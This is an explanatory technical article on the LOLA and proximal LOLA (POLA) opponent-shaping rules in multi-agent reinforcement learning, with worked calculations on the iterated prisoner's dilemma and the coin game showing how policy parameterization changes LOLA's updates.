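# Proximal LOLA and the dependence of opponent shaping on policy parameterization

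## What are LOLA and reciprocity, and in which games are they tested?

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a learning rule for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents improve by trial and error and each one's reward depends on what the others do. A LOLA agent predicts how the other agent will adjust its behaviour next and takes its own influence on that adjustment into account when it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may be a partner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced the rule and showed pairs of LOLA agents learning to cooperate in a repeated game where ordinary learners end up defecting on each other.

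In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA often fails to produce cooperation when neural networks represent the agents' behaviour, partly because the outcome depends on how that behaviour is encoded as numbers. They designed a later version, Proximal LOLA (POLA), to remove this dependence. Both rules were tested mainly in two games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and a small grid world called the coin game. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) were still using both games in November 2026, when they ran tournaments on them for *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*.

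### Policies, returns and naive learning

A policy gives an agent's probability of each action in each state of the game. A computer stores it as a list of numbers called parameters, written $\theta^1$ for agent 1 and $\theta^2$ for agent 2. The map from parameters to policy is the parameterization. The simplest one is a table with one number per state. If there are only two actions, that number is usually a logit, the logarithm of the odds of taking the first action, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns it back into a probability. Logits of 0, 2 and −2 give probabilities of 0.5, about 0.88 and about 0.12. A neural network is another parameterization. Its weights jointly determine the probabilities in all states, so changing one weight can change the agent's behaviour in every state.

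An agent's return is the total reward it can expect over a game, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent $i$ in round $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the game continues for another round. The loss is the negative of the return, $L^i = -J^i$, so minimising one maximises the other. Each agent's return and loss depend on both agents' policies.

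A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agent's policy as fixed. For agent 2, one naive step is

$$\theta^2 \leftarrow \theta^2 - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Nothing in this formula reflects the fact that agent 1 is learning too, and will respond to whatever agent 2 becomes.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

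In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players play the game repeatedly.

Zhao and colleagues write the rewards as a contribution game. Each cooperator puts 1 into a common pot, the pot is multiplied by a cooperation factor $f$, and the two players split it equally regardless of who contributed. If $c$ players cooperate, each receives $cf/2$, minus 1 if that player cooperated. The table gives the rewards at $f = 4/3$. The last column multiplies them by 3 and subtracts 2 to give the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the two papers study the same game.

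| Outcome (own action first) | Own reward | At $f = 4/3$ | Times 3, minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | $f - 1$ | 1/3 | −1 |
| CD | $f/2 - 1$ | −1/3 | −3 |
| DC | $f/2$ | 2/3 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The game is a dilemma only when $f$ lies between 1 and 2. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting keeps the contribution of 1 but loses $f/2$, their half of what it would have produced. Defecting therefore gives a higher payoff whenever $f$ is below 2, whatever the other player does. Mutual cooperation gives each player $f - 1$ and mutual defection gives 0, so mutual cooperation is better only if $f$ is above 1. Within that range, a lower $f$ makes cooperation harder to learn because it reduces the gain from cooperating and increases the gain from defecting. Zhao and colleagues vary $f$ for this reason.

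With one-step memory, an agent sees only what both players did in the previous round. There are five possible states: the start of the game, CC, CD, DC and DD. The agent's own action comes first, so when one agent's state is CD, the other's is DC. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for each state. Foerster and colleagues justify the restriction to one-step memory with Press and Dyson's 2012 result that a player with a good one-step strategy can effectively force the whole game to be played with one-step memory.

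So small a game also allows an exact calculation of the loss, without playing a single round. Let $x_s$ be agent 1's probability of cooperating after outcome $s$, and $y_s$ agent 2's probability after the same round. The two agents choose independently, so the next outcome is CC, CD, DC or DD (from agent 1's side) with probabilities

$$x_s y_s,\quad x_s(1-y_s),\quad (1-x_s)y_s,\quad (1-x_s)(1-y_s).$$

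These four numbers form one row of a matrix $P$, and the four possible values of $s$ give its four rows. This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. The opening probabilities give the distribution $p_0$ of the first outcome in the same way. The expected reward in round $t$ is then $p_0^\top P^t r^i$, where $r^i$ lists the agent's four rewards, and the discounted sum over all rounds has a closed form:

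$$L^i = -\,p_0^\top (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r^i$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. (The matrix printed in the appendix of Foerster and colleagues has a sign slip in its third column; the version above is the right one.) Because the formula is differentiable in all ten probabilities, an experimenter can compute the gradients exactly, and sampling noise cannot explain a failure to cooperate.

### Tit-for-tat and reciprocity

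A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last action. As a one-step policy, tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 at the start, after CC and after DC, and with probability 0 after CD and after DD. It is the standard example of reciprocity, which means cooperating if and only if the other agent cooperates.

Suppose an agent plays against tit-for-tat with $f = 4/3$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, the discount factor that Foerster and colleagues used. If it always cooperates, it earns 1/3 in every round, for a discounted total of about 8.3. If it always defects, it earns 2/3 in the first round and nothing after that. Alternating between the two earns about 4.4. A self-interested agent therefore does best by cooperating, as it does for any $f$ in the dilemma range if $\gamma$ is at least $(2-f)/f$. This threshold rises from 0.5 at $f = 4/3$ to 0.82 at $f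 = 1.1$, so experiments on cooperation need a discount factor close to 1.

An unconditional cooperator gives its partner no reason to cooperate. Against it, constant defection earns 2/3 a round and cooperation 1/3, and a learning opponent will find this out. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not count unconditional cooperation as a success, and they exclude from their comparison methods that reach it by changing what the agents want, such as by adding a reward for fairness. The agents in this line of work stay selfish, and the aim is for them to learn policies that make cooperation the other side's best choice too.

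Such policies exist in the IPD, but so do bad ones that are just as stable. Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Two players who always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, and there are infinitely many others. The learning rule and the starting point determine which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches.

Naive learners that start near random play learn to defect. If agent 1 cooperates half the time whatever has happened, agent 2 cannot influence it, so each act of cooperation just lowers agent 2's payoff by a third of a point. The gradient therefore lowers agent 2's probability of cooperating in every state, and the same happens to agent 1. Over 20 runs at $f = 4/3$, Zhao and colleagues' naive learners ended up cooperating with probability 0.02 in the first round, 0.19 after mutual cooperation and 0.00 after mutual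 defection. Naive learning can find tit-for-tat if it starts close enough, but it never did so from near-random policies.

### The LOLA update

A LOLA agent does not minimise its loss against the opponent as it is now. It minimises the loss it would have after the opponent has taken one naive step. For agent 1, the objective is

$$L^1\big(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)\big)$$

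and agent 1 takes a gradient step on this with respect to $\theta^1$, with a step size $\alpha$ of its own. The opponent's imagined update is the inner step, and agent 1's own update is the outer step. What matters is that $\theta^1$ appears twice. It appears directly, as the policy agent 1 will play, and again inside the inner step, because the direction in which agent 2 wants to move depends on how agent 1 behaves. LOLA differentiates through both. The gradient thus has one part that asks how to play well against the updated opponent, and another that asks how to change the update itself.

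The second part produces reciprocity. LookAhead, an earlier rule published by Zhang and Lesser in 2010, also predicts the opponent's next step, but it treats the prediction as fixed and responds to it. According to Zhao and colleagues, this leads to unconditional defection.

A small calculation shows how the shaping part works. Let agent 2 still cooperate half the time in every state, and let agent 1 cooperate with probability $a$ after agent 2 has cooperated and with probability $b$ after it has defected. At $f = 4/3$, cooperating now costs agent 2 a third of a point. It also raises the chance that agent 1 cooperates in the next round by $a - b$, and agent 1's cooperation is worth 2/3 to agent 2, discounted by 0.96. The net gain to agent 2 from cooperating is

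$$-\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.64\,(a - b).$$

When $a = b$, this is the naive case, and agent 2 drifts towards defection. Any gap between $a$ and $b$ slows the drift, and a gap above 0.52 reverses it. Agent 1 gains 2/3 of a point each time agent 2 cooperates. Differentiating through agent 2's step therefore adds a term to agent 1's gradient that favors raising $a$ and lowering $b$, which makes agent 1 more like tit-for-tat. A naive learner's gradient lacks this term.

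The direct part of the gradient still favours defection, and the inner step size $\eta$ determines which part dominates. Zhao and colleagues report that, starting from near-random tabular policies, a sufficiently large $\eta$ always moved LOLA towards tit-for-tat, which means cooperating exactly when the opponent last cooperated. At $f = 4/3$, their tabular LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat to two decimal places in all five states. In the original experiments, over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and pairs of naive learners −1.98, where −1 is full cooperation and −2 is full defection. Lee and colleagues replicated this result in 2026, with averages of −1.04 and −1.98.

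It is less obvious why two agents that each try to steer the other should settle on fair cooperation, since LOLA can also exploit. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, which is better for both than mutual defection but uneven. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, attribute the fair outcome between two LOLA agents to the short look-ahead. The imagined naive learner starts from the other LOLA agent's actual parameters and is still close to them after one or a few steps. Each agent is therefore in effect playing against another shaper that won't give in, so extortion (pushing the other into cooperating on unfair terms) fails. When they let the imagined opponent take many steps, it moved far from the real one. Both agents then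 learned to extort, cooperation broke down, and both ended with low rewards, although a fresh naive learner trained against one of these policies did give in. LOLA's reciprocity therefore depends on the short look-ahead and does not follow from opponent shaping alone.

The objective above is the direct form of LOLA, which Zhao and colleagues use throughout. The 2017 paper did not differentiate it as it stands. Assuming a small inner step $\Delta\theta^2$, Foerster and colleagues replaced the objective with a first-order Taylor expansion,

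$$L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^\top \nabla_{\theta^2} L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

and, when differentiating the second term, let only $\Delta\theta^2$ vary with $\theta^1$. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, set the expanded and the direct form side by side and call the direct one "exact LOLA". The name invites confusion, since "LOLA-Ex" in the 2017 paper is the expanded form with exactly computed gradients. In Zhao and colleagues' experience the direct form gives better and more consistent results and is easier to program.

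### The coin game

In the IPD, an agent cooperates or defects with a single action. Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed the coin game in 2017 as a related but harder game in which cooperating or defecting takes several moves. In Zhao and colleagues' version, a red agent and a blue agent move around a 3×3 grid that always holds one coin, either red or blue. An agent collects the coin by reaching its cell, and a coin of the other colour then appears. Collecting any coin earns 1 point. If the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

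Cooperation here means picking up only coins of one's own colour. If both agents grab every coin, each gains as much as it loses and the expected reward is zero. If both cooperate, each can earn at most 1/3 of a point per time step on average, or one coin every three steps.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) makes the link to the prisoner's dilemma explicit by assuming that some agent picks up a coin at every step. Two cooperators then earn 0.5 each per step, and two defectors earn 0. The paper gives a lone defector 1.5, which is too high because an agent can earn at most 1 from the single coin available at each step. If each agent gets half of the coins they both pursue, the lone defector earns 0.75 and its victim −0.25. The four rewards are still ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma.

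The coin game tests a learning rule in ways the small IPD cannot. The return has no closed formula, so the agents must estimate their losses, and the derivatives of those losses, from sampled games. A table of five probabilities is also too small to describe a policy, so experimenters use recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They usually measure cooperation by the share of collected coins that match the collector's colour, which is about one half for agents that ignore colour.

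Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because the rules vary. In the 2017 LOLA experiments, each new coin had a random colour. The version in *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library of multi-agent environments, has a grid whose edges wrap around, and each collected coin reappears in the same colour. Lee and colleagues also use a wrap-around grid, but keep a red and a blue coin on it at all times, so an agent can always go after its own coin.

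## Why can two identical policies learn differently under LOLA?

LOLA takes steps in parameter space, but the game's rewards depend only on what the agents do. The same policy can be parameterized in many ways, and a step of a given size may change behaviour by different amounts or in different directions depending on the parameterization. Two pairs of agents can therefore start with identical behaviour, follow the same rule with the same step sizes, and behave differently after a single update. Zhao and colleagues identified this as a previously unknown problem with LOLA. In their experiments, it affected which equilibrium the agents reached, not just how quickly they reached it.

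### Three ways to write down one policy

Two policies are identical if they give the same action probabilities in every state. Identical policies can have different parameters in at least three ways, and Zhao and colleagues give an example of each.

The mildest change to the parameterization is a change of basis. Zhao and colleagues multiply the five parameters of a tabular policy by a fixed matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ to get the logits, $z = \mathbf{Q}\theta$, instead of using the parameters directly as logits. Because $\mathbf{Q}$ is invertible, an agent can still produce any logits $z$ by setting its parameters to $\mathbf{Q}^{-1}z$. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) reserves the word "reparametrization" for cases like this, where a smooth map with a smooth inverse connects two parameter spaces.

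Replacing the table with a neural network is a bigger change. A network usually has far more weights than the five probabilities it has to produce, so its weights can't be mapped one-to-one to the entries of a table.

Finally, one network can produce the same policy with two different sets of weights. Many networks use hidden units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output the same. Kristiadi and colleagues call this a symmetry rather than a reparametrization, because both sets of weights are points in the same parameter space. Their remedy for reparametrization doesn't cover symmetries, which they leave to future work.

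### How a gradient step moves the policy

Suppose a program stores a single logit $z$ in units of ten, so that $z = 10\theta$. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is ten times the gradient with respect to $z$, so the step in $\theta$ is ten times as large. Each change in $\theta$ also changes the logit by ten times as much. Starting from the same policy with the same learning rate, the logit therefore moves 100 times as far as it would if the program stored it directly.

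The general case has the same two factors. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $k$ gives the change in logit $z_s$ per small change in parameter $\theta_k$. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta L = J^\top \nabla_z L$. A gradient step changes the parameters by $-\alpha J^\top \nabla_z L$, and this moves the logits by

$$\Delta z \approx -\alpha\, J J^\top \nabla_z L = -\alpha\, G\, \nabla_z L, \qquad G = JJ^\top.$$

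For an ordinary table, $J$ and $G$ are both the identity matrix, and each logit follows its own derivative. In any other parameterization, the diagonal entries of $G$ scale how far each logit moves in response to its own derivative, and the off-diagonal entries let the derivative in one state change the logit in another. If $G$ were only a multiple of the identity, a different step size $\alpha$ would cancel its effect, but no single step size can cancel unequal diagonal entries or nonzero off-diagonal ones.

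The problem arises because gradient descent subtracts a list of derivatives from a list of positions, and Kristiadi and colleagues point out that these two kinds of list transform differently. A change of coordinates with Jacobian $A$ multiplies a small displacement by $A$, but it multiplies the derivatives by the inverse transpose of $A$. These two matrices are equal only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection. Plain gradient descent treats a unit of any parameter as the same distance as a unit of any other, whichever parameterization is used. A learner that converted its original measure of distance to the new coordinates would follow the same path in both, apart from errors that grow with the step size. Natural gradient methods get a similar effect by measuring distance between the probability distributions themselves.

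### The two matrices in a LOLA update

For a LOLA agent, the matrix comes in twice. Treat both losses as functions of the logits $z^1$ and $z^2$, and let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the two agents' matrices. The opponent's imagined naive step leads to

$$\tilde z^2 = z^2 - \eta\, G_2 \nabla_{z^2} L^2(z^1, z^2),$$

and agent 1's objective is $F(z^1) = L^1(z^1, \tilde z^2)$. Its gradient has a direct part and a part that runs through the opponent's step:

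$$\nabla_{z^1} F = \nabla_{z^1} L^1 \;-\; \eta\, \frac{\partial^2 L^2}{\partial z^1 \partial z^2}\, G_2\, \nabla_{z^2} L^1.$$

Both gradients of $L^1$ are those at the updated opponent $\tilde z^2$. The second part is the shaping term. Its last factor, $\nabla_{z^2}L^1$, measures how agent 1's loss responds to each of agent 2's logits. $G_2$ weights these effects by how readily agent 2's parameters produce each change. The mixed second derivative measures how each of agent 1's logits alters the direction in which agent 2 wants to move. Agent 1 then takes its own step, which brings in its own matrix:

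$$\Delta z^1 \approx -\alpha\, G_1\left[\nabla_{z^1} L^1 - \eta\, \frac{\partial^2 L^2}{\partial z^1 \partial z^2}\, G_2\, \nabla_{z^2} L^1\right].$$

$G_1$ multiplies the whole bracket. If $G_1$ is invertible, the product is zero only where the bracket is zero, so agent 1's own parameterization cannot create or remove stationary points of $F$. It can still change the agent's path, and therefore which basin of attraction (the set of starting points that lead to a particular outcome) the agent falls into. This matters a great deal in the IPD, where mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat both lie at the edge of the policy space, with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 and infinite logits. The agents approach one of these outcomes without reaching it, so the direction of their early steps can decide which one they approach.

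$G_2$ is inside the bracket, so it changes the objective itself. Even with a perfect optimiser that found the minimum of $F$ regardless of its own parameters, agent 1 could arrive at different policies against two opponents that behave identically, because it would imagine different next steps for them. When two LOLA agents play each other, each agent's matrix redirects that agent's own step and also appears in the other agent's objective.

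An agent that minimises a fixed loss alone has only the outer matrix. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the same product $JJ^\top$ for this case, in the limit of infinitely small steps. If the loss has only one stationary point and $G$ stays invertible, the parameterization affects the learner's path and speed but not where it ends up. If the loss has many minima, the path determines which one the learner finds. One of the paper's examples stores each number as a square, $w_i = x_i^2$, which makes the matrix diagonal with entries $4w_i$, so numbers close to zero hardly move while large ones move quickly. An ordinary learner is therefore already affected by its own parameterization, and LOLA adds a dependence on the other agent's. With two naive learners, neither one's loss contains the other's matrix, so a change of parameterization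 may change their paths, but if the matrices are invertible, the points at which both stop learning stay the same.

The formula is exact for a change of basis. The logits are then a linear function of the parameters, so $J = \mathbf{Q}$ everywhere and the size of the step makes no difference. For a neural network, the formula holds only to first order, because $J$ changes with the weights. The exact shaping term for a network contains $J_2 \tilde J_2^\top$ in place of $G_2$, where $\tilde J_2$ is the opponent's Jacobian after the imagined step. The error can matter in practice. Lee and colleagues use the same linear relation to find the change in a policy network's 1,314 parameters that will shift its five log-odds by chosen amounts. They make the change in three steps and recompute $J$ for each one.

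### A change of basis worked out in numbers

The matrix $\mathbf{Q}^1$ that Zhao and colleagues chose for agent 1 turns its five parameters into logits as follows:

$$z_{\text{CD}} = \theta_{\text{CD}}, \qquad z_s = \theta_s - 2\,\theta_{\text{CD}} \quad \text{for } s = \text{DD, DC, CC and start}.$$

The parameter for CD still sets the logit after CD, but twice its value is also subtracted from the logit in each of the other four states. Agent 2's matrix does the same from agent 2's side. For both agents, the special state is therefore the one in which the agent has just cooperated and the other has defected. With the states in the order DD, DC, CD, CC, start, multiplying $\mathbf{Q}^1$ by its transpose gives

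$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 & -2 & 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 & -2 & 4 & 4 \\ -2 & -2 & 1 & -2 & -2 \\ 4 & 4 & -2 & 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 & -2 & 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a gradient step would lower every logit of an ordinary tabular policy by 1. Here, four of the parameters still fall by 1. The CD parameter gets a push of −1 from its own state and +2 from each of the other four, because raising it lowers their logits, so it rises by 7. The logit after CD therefore also rises by 7, and each of the others falls by 1 + 14 = 15. The table compares this with a push of the same size towards tit-for-tat.

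| State (own action first) | Equal push, plain table | Equal push, with $\mathbf{Q}^1$ | Tit-for-tat push, plain table | Tit-for-tat push, with $\mathbf{Q}^1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | −1 | −15 | −1 | +9 |
| DC | −1 | −15 | +1 | +11 |
| CD | −1 | +7 | −1 | −5 |
| CC | −1 | −15 | +1 | +11 |
| Start | −1 | −15 | +1 | +11 |

$\mathbf{Q}^1$ doesn't affect the differences among the logits of the four linked states. After the tit-for-tat push, the logit for DC has risen by 2 relative to the logit for DD in either parameterization. But with $\mathbf{Q}^1$, the four logits also move up or down together by a much larger amount, which outweighs the differences that reciprocity depends on.

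The policies that LOLA learned in this basis look like the result of the equal push. At $f = 1.33$, averaged over 20 runs and both agents, the probability of cooperating was 0.96 after CD and 0.00 in all the other states. In the plain table, the same rule had learned tit-for-tat. Cooperating after CD barely helps the agents, because two players who open with defection and keep defecting after DD almost never reach CD. Zhao and colleagues tuned both of LOLA's step sizes and reported the best results they found, so a badly chosen step size alone does not explain the failure.

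The equal push is a made-up gradient used for illustration. For naive learners that cooperate half the time in every state, with $f = 4/3$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, the real gradient pushes the logits down by 0.5 in each of the four states that follow an outcome, and by 0.08 at the start, which occurs only once per game. After multiplication by $\mathbf{Q}^1$, the logits fall by 5.8 after DD, DC and CC and by 5.4 at the start, but rise by 2.7 after CD. This is the same pattern as in the table.

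At this starting point, changing $G_2$ alone changes the shaping term. If both agents use plain tables and the inner step is small, shaping pushes agent 1's logits up by $0.48\eta$ after DC and CC and down by $0.48\eta$ after DD and CD. This push is towards tit-for-tat, and by this estimate it outweighs the direct push towards defection once $\eta$ is a little above 1. If only agent 2 uses the transformed basis, the push becomes $+2.8\eta$ after DC and CC and $-4.8\eta$ after DD and CD. Neither agent's behaviour has changed, but the slope of agent 1's objective now favours punishing defection over rewarding cooperation.

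These figures, which show a stronger shaping term in the transformed basis, hold only for a small $\eta$. At $\eta = 1$, the imagined naive step lowers a plain-table opponent's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.38, but in the transformed basis the probability drops to 0.003 in three of the four outcome states. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so a further change in agent 2's logits hardly affects its behavior, and agent 1's estimated gain from steering it is small. Raising $\eta$ makes LOLA learn tit-for-tat in a plain table, but in the transformed basis a large $\eta$ weakens the shaping term. This probably helps explain why tuning did not fix LOLA, though a calculation for one update cannot establish what happens over a whole run.

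### Tables, networks and two sets of weights

Neural networks create links between states even when nobody designs those links. In the one-step IPD, Zhao and colleagues' networks receive six inputs. Three indicate whether the agent last cooperated, last defected or is at the start of the game, and the other three indicate the same for the opponent. States that share an action therefore share an input and the weights attached to it.

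Even a single linear layer shows this effect. Each logit is the weight for the agent's own last action plus the weight for the opponent's. The layer's matrix $G$ has 2 on the diagonal, 1 for two outcomes that share an action (such as DC and CC) and 0 for two that share none (such as DC and CD). An equal push of −1 in every state becomes −4 after each of the four outcomes, while a tit-for-tat push of ±1 becomes only ±2. A plain table would treat the two pushes alike, but the linear layer moves twice as readily towards cooperating or defecting in every state as towards reciprocity. $G$ is also not invertible, because the logits for DD and CC must have the same sum as those for DC and CD. The agent can therefore get stuck where a table would keep learning. Hidden layers can remove this restriction, but the states still share weights.

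How strongly a network links its states also depends on its current weights. Li and colleagues note that two parameter settings with the same output can have different matrices $JJ^\top$. A toy network with three weights is enough to show it. Let the logits in two states be $z_1 = ab$ and $z_2 = ac$, where both states share the weight $a$. The weights $(a, b, c) = (2, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 2, 2)$ both give logits of 1, or a probability of about 0.73 in each state. Their matrices are

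$$\begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 4 \\ 4 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the gradient pushes both logits down equally, the second network moves a little less than twice as fast as the first (8.25 versus 4.5 per unit of step size). If it pushes one logit up and the other down, the first network moves 16 times as fast as the second (4 versus 0.25). An agent with the second set of weights can easily learn to defect everywhere, but it learns very slowly to treat the two states differently.

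This asymmetry fits a suggestion by Zhao and colleagues, who believe the opponent's imagined step depends less on the parameterization than the agent's own step does, because the imagined step usually points towards defection in every state. The agent has to learn reciprocity through its own step, which requires second derivatives. Zhao and colleagues offer this to explain one of their results and did not test it separately.

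"Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tests whether LOLA can update the same policy differently when it is represented by different weights. The experiment uses the one-step IPD with $f = 1.33$ and two neural networks that have the same architecture and policy but different weights. After a single LOLA update with the same step sizes, the two networks had very different probabilities of cooperating after DD, DC, CD and CC. With an approximate form of POLA, the updated policies were much more similar, though not identical.

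This demonstration that LOLA can separate two identical policies is hard to dispute. The policies behaved identically in the game beforehand, and a single update leaves no time for differences to build up from anything else. It provides less evidence about how large the effect usually is, because the paper shows only one pair of networks and gives no figure for the distance between the updated policies. The plot was put together by hand from the program's output, as the GitHub account Silent-Zebra notes in *Proximal Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness (POLA)*, the repository for the paper's code. A single update also cannot show whether the two networks would have ended up in different equilibria. The evidence for that comes from full training runs. The change of basis is the cleanest case because the agents have the same number of parameters as with a plain table and can represent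 exactly the same policies.

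## How does proximal LOLA remove the dependence on parameters?

The matrices $G_1$ and $G_2$ appear in a LOLA update because a gradient step measures distance between parameters. POLA measures distance between policies instead. To make this change, Zhao and colleagues first rewrite the gradient step as an optimisation problem in which distance is a separate term that they can replace.

### The gradient step as an optimisation problem

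The proximal operator takes a point $v$ and looks for a point that makes a function $f$ small without being far from $v$:

$$\operatorname{prox}_{\lambda f}(v) = \arg\min_x \left( f(x) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\|x - v\|^2 \right)$$

The second term is a penalty on squared distance, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes it stricter. Now replace $f$ with its tangent at $v$, which is $f(v) + \nabla f(v)^\top (x - v)$. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $\nabla f(v) + (x - v)/\lambda = 0$, and therefore

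$$x = v - \lambda\,\nabla f(v).$$

This is an ordinary gradient step of size $\lambda$. Gradient descent is therefore a simplified proximal method that replaces the function with its tangent and penalises the squared distance between two lists of parameters. If a program stores a logit in units of ten, so that $z = 10\theta$, the same change in the logit incurs only a hundredth of the penalty, which is why the logit moved 100 times as far in the earlier example.

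### The two nested problems of ideal POLA

Zhao and colleagues call an update rule $u$ invariant to policy parameterization if identical starting policies always lead to identical updated policies. Formally, let $\theta^i$ and $\psi^i$ be two lists of parameters that give agent $i$ the same policy, for both agents. An invariant rule then satisfies

$$\pi_{u(\theta^1,\,\theta^2)} = \pi_{u(\psi^1,\,\psi^2)}.$$

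The updated parameters may differ. The condition covers changes to both agents' parameters, so an invariant rule has to remove the influence of $G_1$ and $G_2$.

Ideal POLA is the exact update that meets this condition. Let $\phi^1$ be a candidate for agent 1's new parameters. Agent 1 imagines that the opponent would respond to this candidate by solving a proximal problem of its own:

$$\hat\theta^2(\phi^1) = \arg\min_{\phi^2} \Big( L^2(\pi_{\phi^1}, \pi_{\phi^2}) + \beta_{\text{in}}\, D(\pi_{\theta^2} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi^2}) \Big)$$

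Agent 1 then chooses the candidate that does best against the response it would provoke:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \arg\min_{\phi^1} \Big( L^1(\pi_{\phi^1}, \pi_{\hat\theta^2(\phi^1)}) + \beta_{\text{out}}\, D(\pi_{\theta^1} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi^1}) \Big)$$

$D$ is a divergence between policies, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Zhao and colleagues use the KL divergence, averaged over states. In a state with two actions, where the old policy takes the first with probability $p_0$ and the new one with probability $p$, it is

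$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = p_0 \ln\frac{p_0}{p} + (1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}.$$

The penalties $\beta_{\text{in}}$ and $\beta_{\text{out}}$ play the role of LOLA's step sizes, except that a larger penalty gives a shorter step. The imagined opponent is still a naive learner, because it treats agent 1's candidate policy as fixed. With more than two agents, each of the others responds to agent 1's candidate in the same way and assumes that the remaining agents keep their old policies.

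*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) states that a shaping term arises whenever the opponent updates some internal state by a differentiable rule that depends on the shaper's parameters. In LOLA, this state is the opponent's parameters and the rule is a gradient step, while in ideal POLA the state is in effect the opponent's policy.

### Why the update is invariant

Suppose two pairs of agents have the same policies but different parameters. For any candidate $\phi^1$, the opponent's objective is the same function of $\phi^2$ in both pairs. This is because the loss $L^2(\pi_{\phi^1}, \pi_{\phi^2})$ does not depend on the opponent's old parameters, and the penalty depends on them only through the old policy, which is the same in both pairs. If the objective has a unique minimiser, the opponent's response is therefore also the same.

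Agent 1's objective also has two terms, a loss and a penalty. The loss is the same in both cases because the opponent responds identically to each candidate policy, and the penalty is the same because agent 1's old policy is the same. The two objectives are therefore again the same function, and minimising them gives the same updated policy.

The argument requires only that the losses and the divergence depend on policies alone, and it works for any values of the penalties. The old parameters matter only because they specify the policy from which $D$ measures distance.

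### How LOLA follows from POLA

To get LOLA back, start with the opponent's problem and hold $\phi^1$ fixed. Replace $L^2$ with its tangent in the opponent's parameters at $\theta^2$, replace the divergence with $\|\phi^2 - \theta^2\|^2$, and set $\beta_{\text{in}} = 1/(2\eta)$. By the calculation for the proximal operator, the solution is

$$\hat\theta^2(\phi^1) = \theta^2 - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\pi_{\phi^1}, \pi_{\theta^2}),$$

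which is LOLA's inner step, and still a function of $\phi^1$. Insert it into agent 1's loss to get $F(\phi^1) = L^1(\pi_{\phi^1}, \pi_{\hat\theta^2(\phi^1)})$. Now replace $F$ with its tangent at $\theta^1$, replace the outer divergence with $\|\phi^1 - \theta^1\|^2$, and set $\beta_{\text{out}} = 1/(2\alpha)$. The solution is $\theta^1 - \alpha\nabla F(\theta^1)$, which is the direct form of LOLA. (This is not the Taylor expansion of the 2017 paper, because it expands around agent 1's own parameters and not the opponent's.)

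Both replacements make the update depend on how the policy is parameterized. Rescaling the logits is enough to change the update when the squared distance is used. The tangent introduces a dependence only if the map between two parameterizations is nonlinear, because a straight line in one then becomes a curve in the other.

### A game with one state

The difference shows up in a problem with a single state and two actions. Suppose an agent takes the first action with probability $p$, starts from $p_0 = 0.5$, and has the loss $-gp$, so that $g$ is the reward for raising $p$. With a KL penalty, it minimises $-gp + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

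$$\frac{p - p_0}{p(1-p)} = \frac{g}{\beta}.$$

For $g/\beta = 1$ this simplifies to $p^2 = 0.5$, so $p = 0.707$. No parameters appear in the equation, so the policy is the same whether the agent stores $\theta$ with $p = \sigma(\theta)$, which gives $\theta = 0.88$, or with $p = \sigma(3\theta)$, which gives $\theta = 0.29$.

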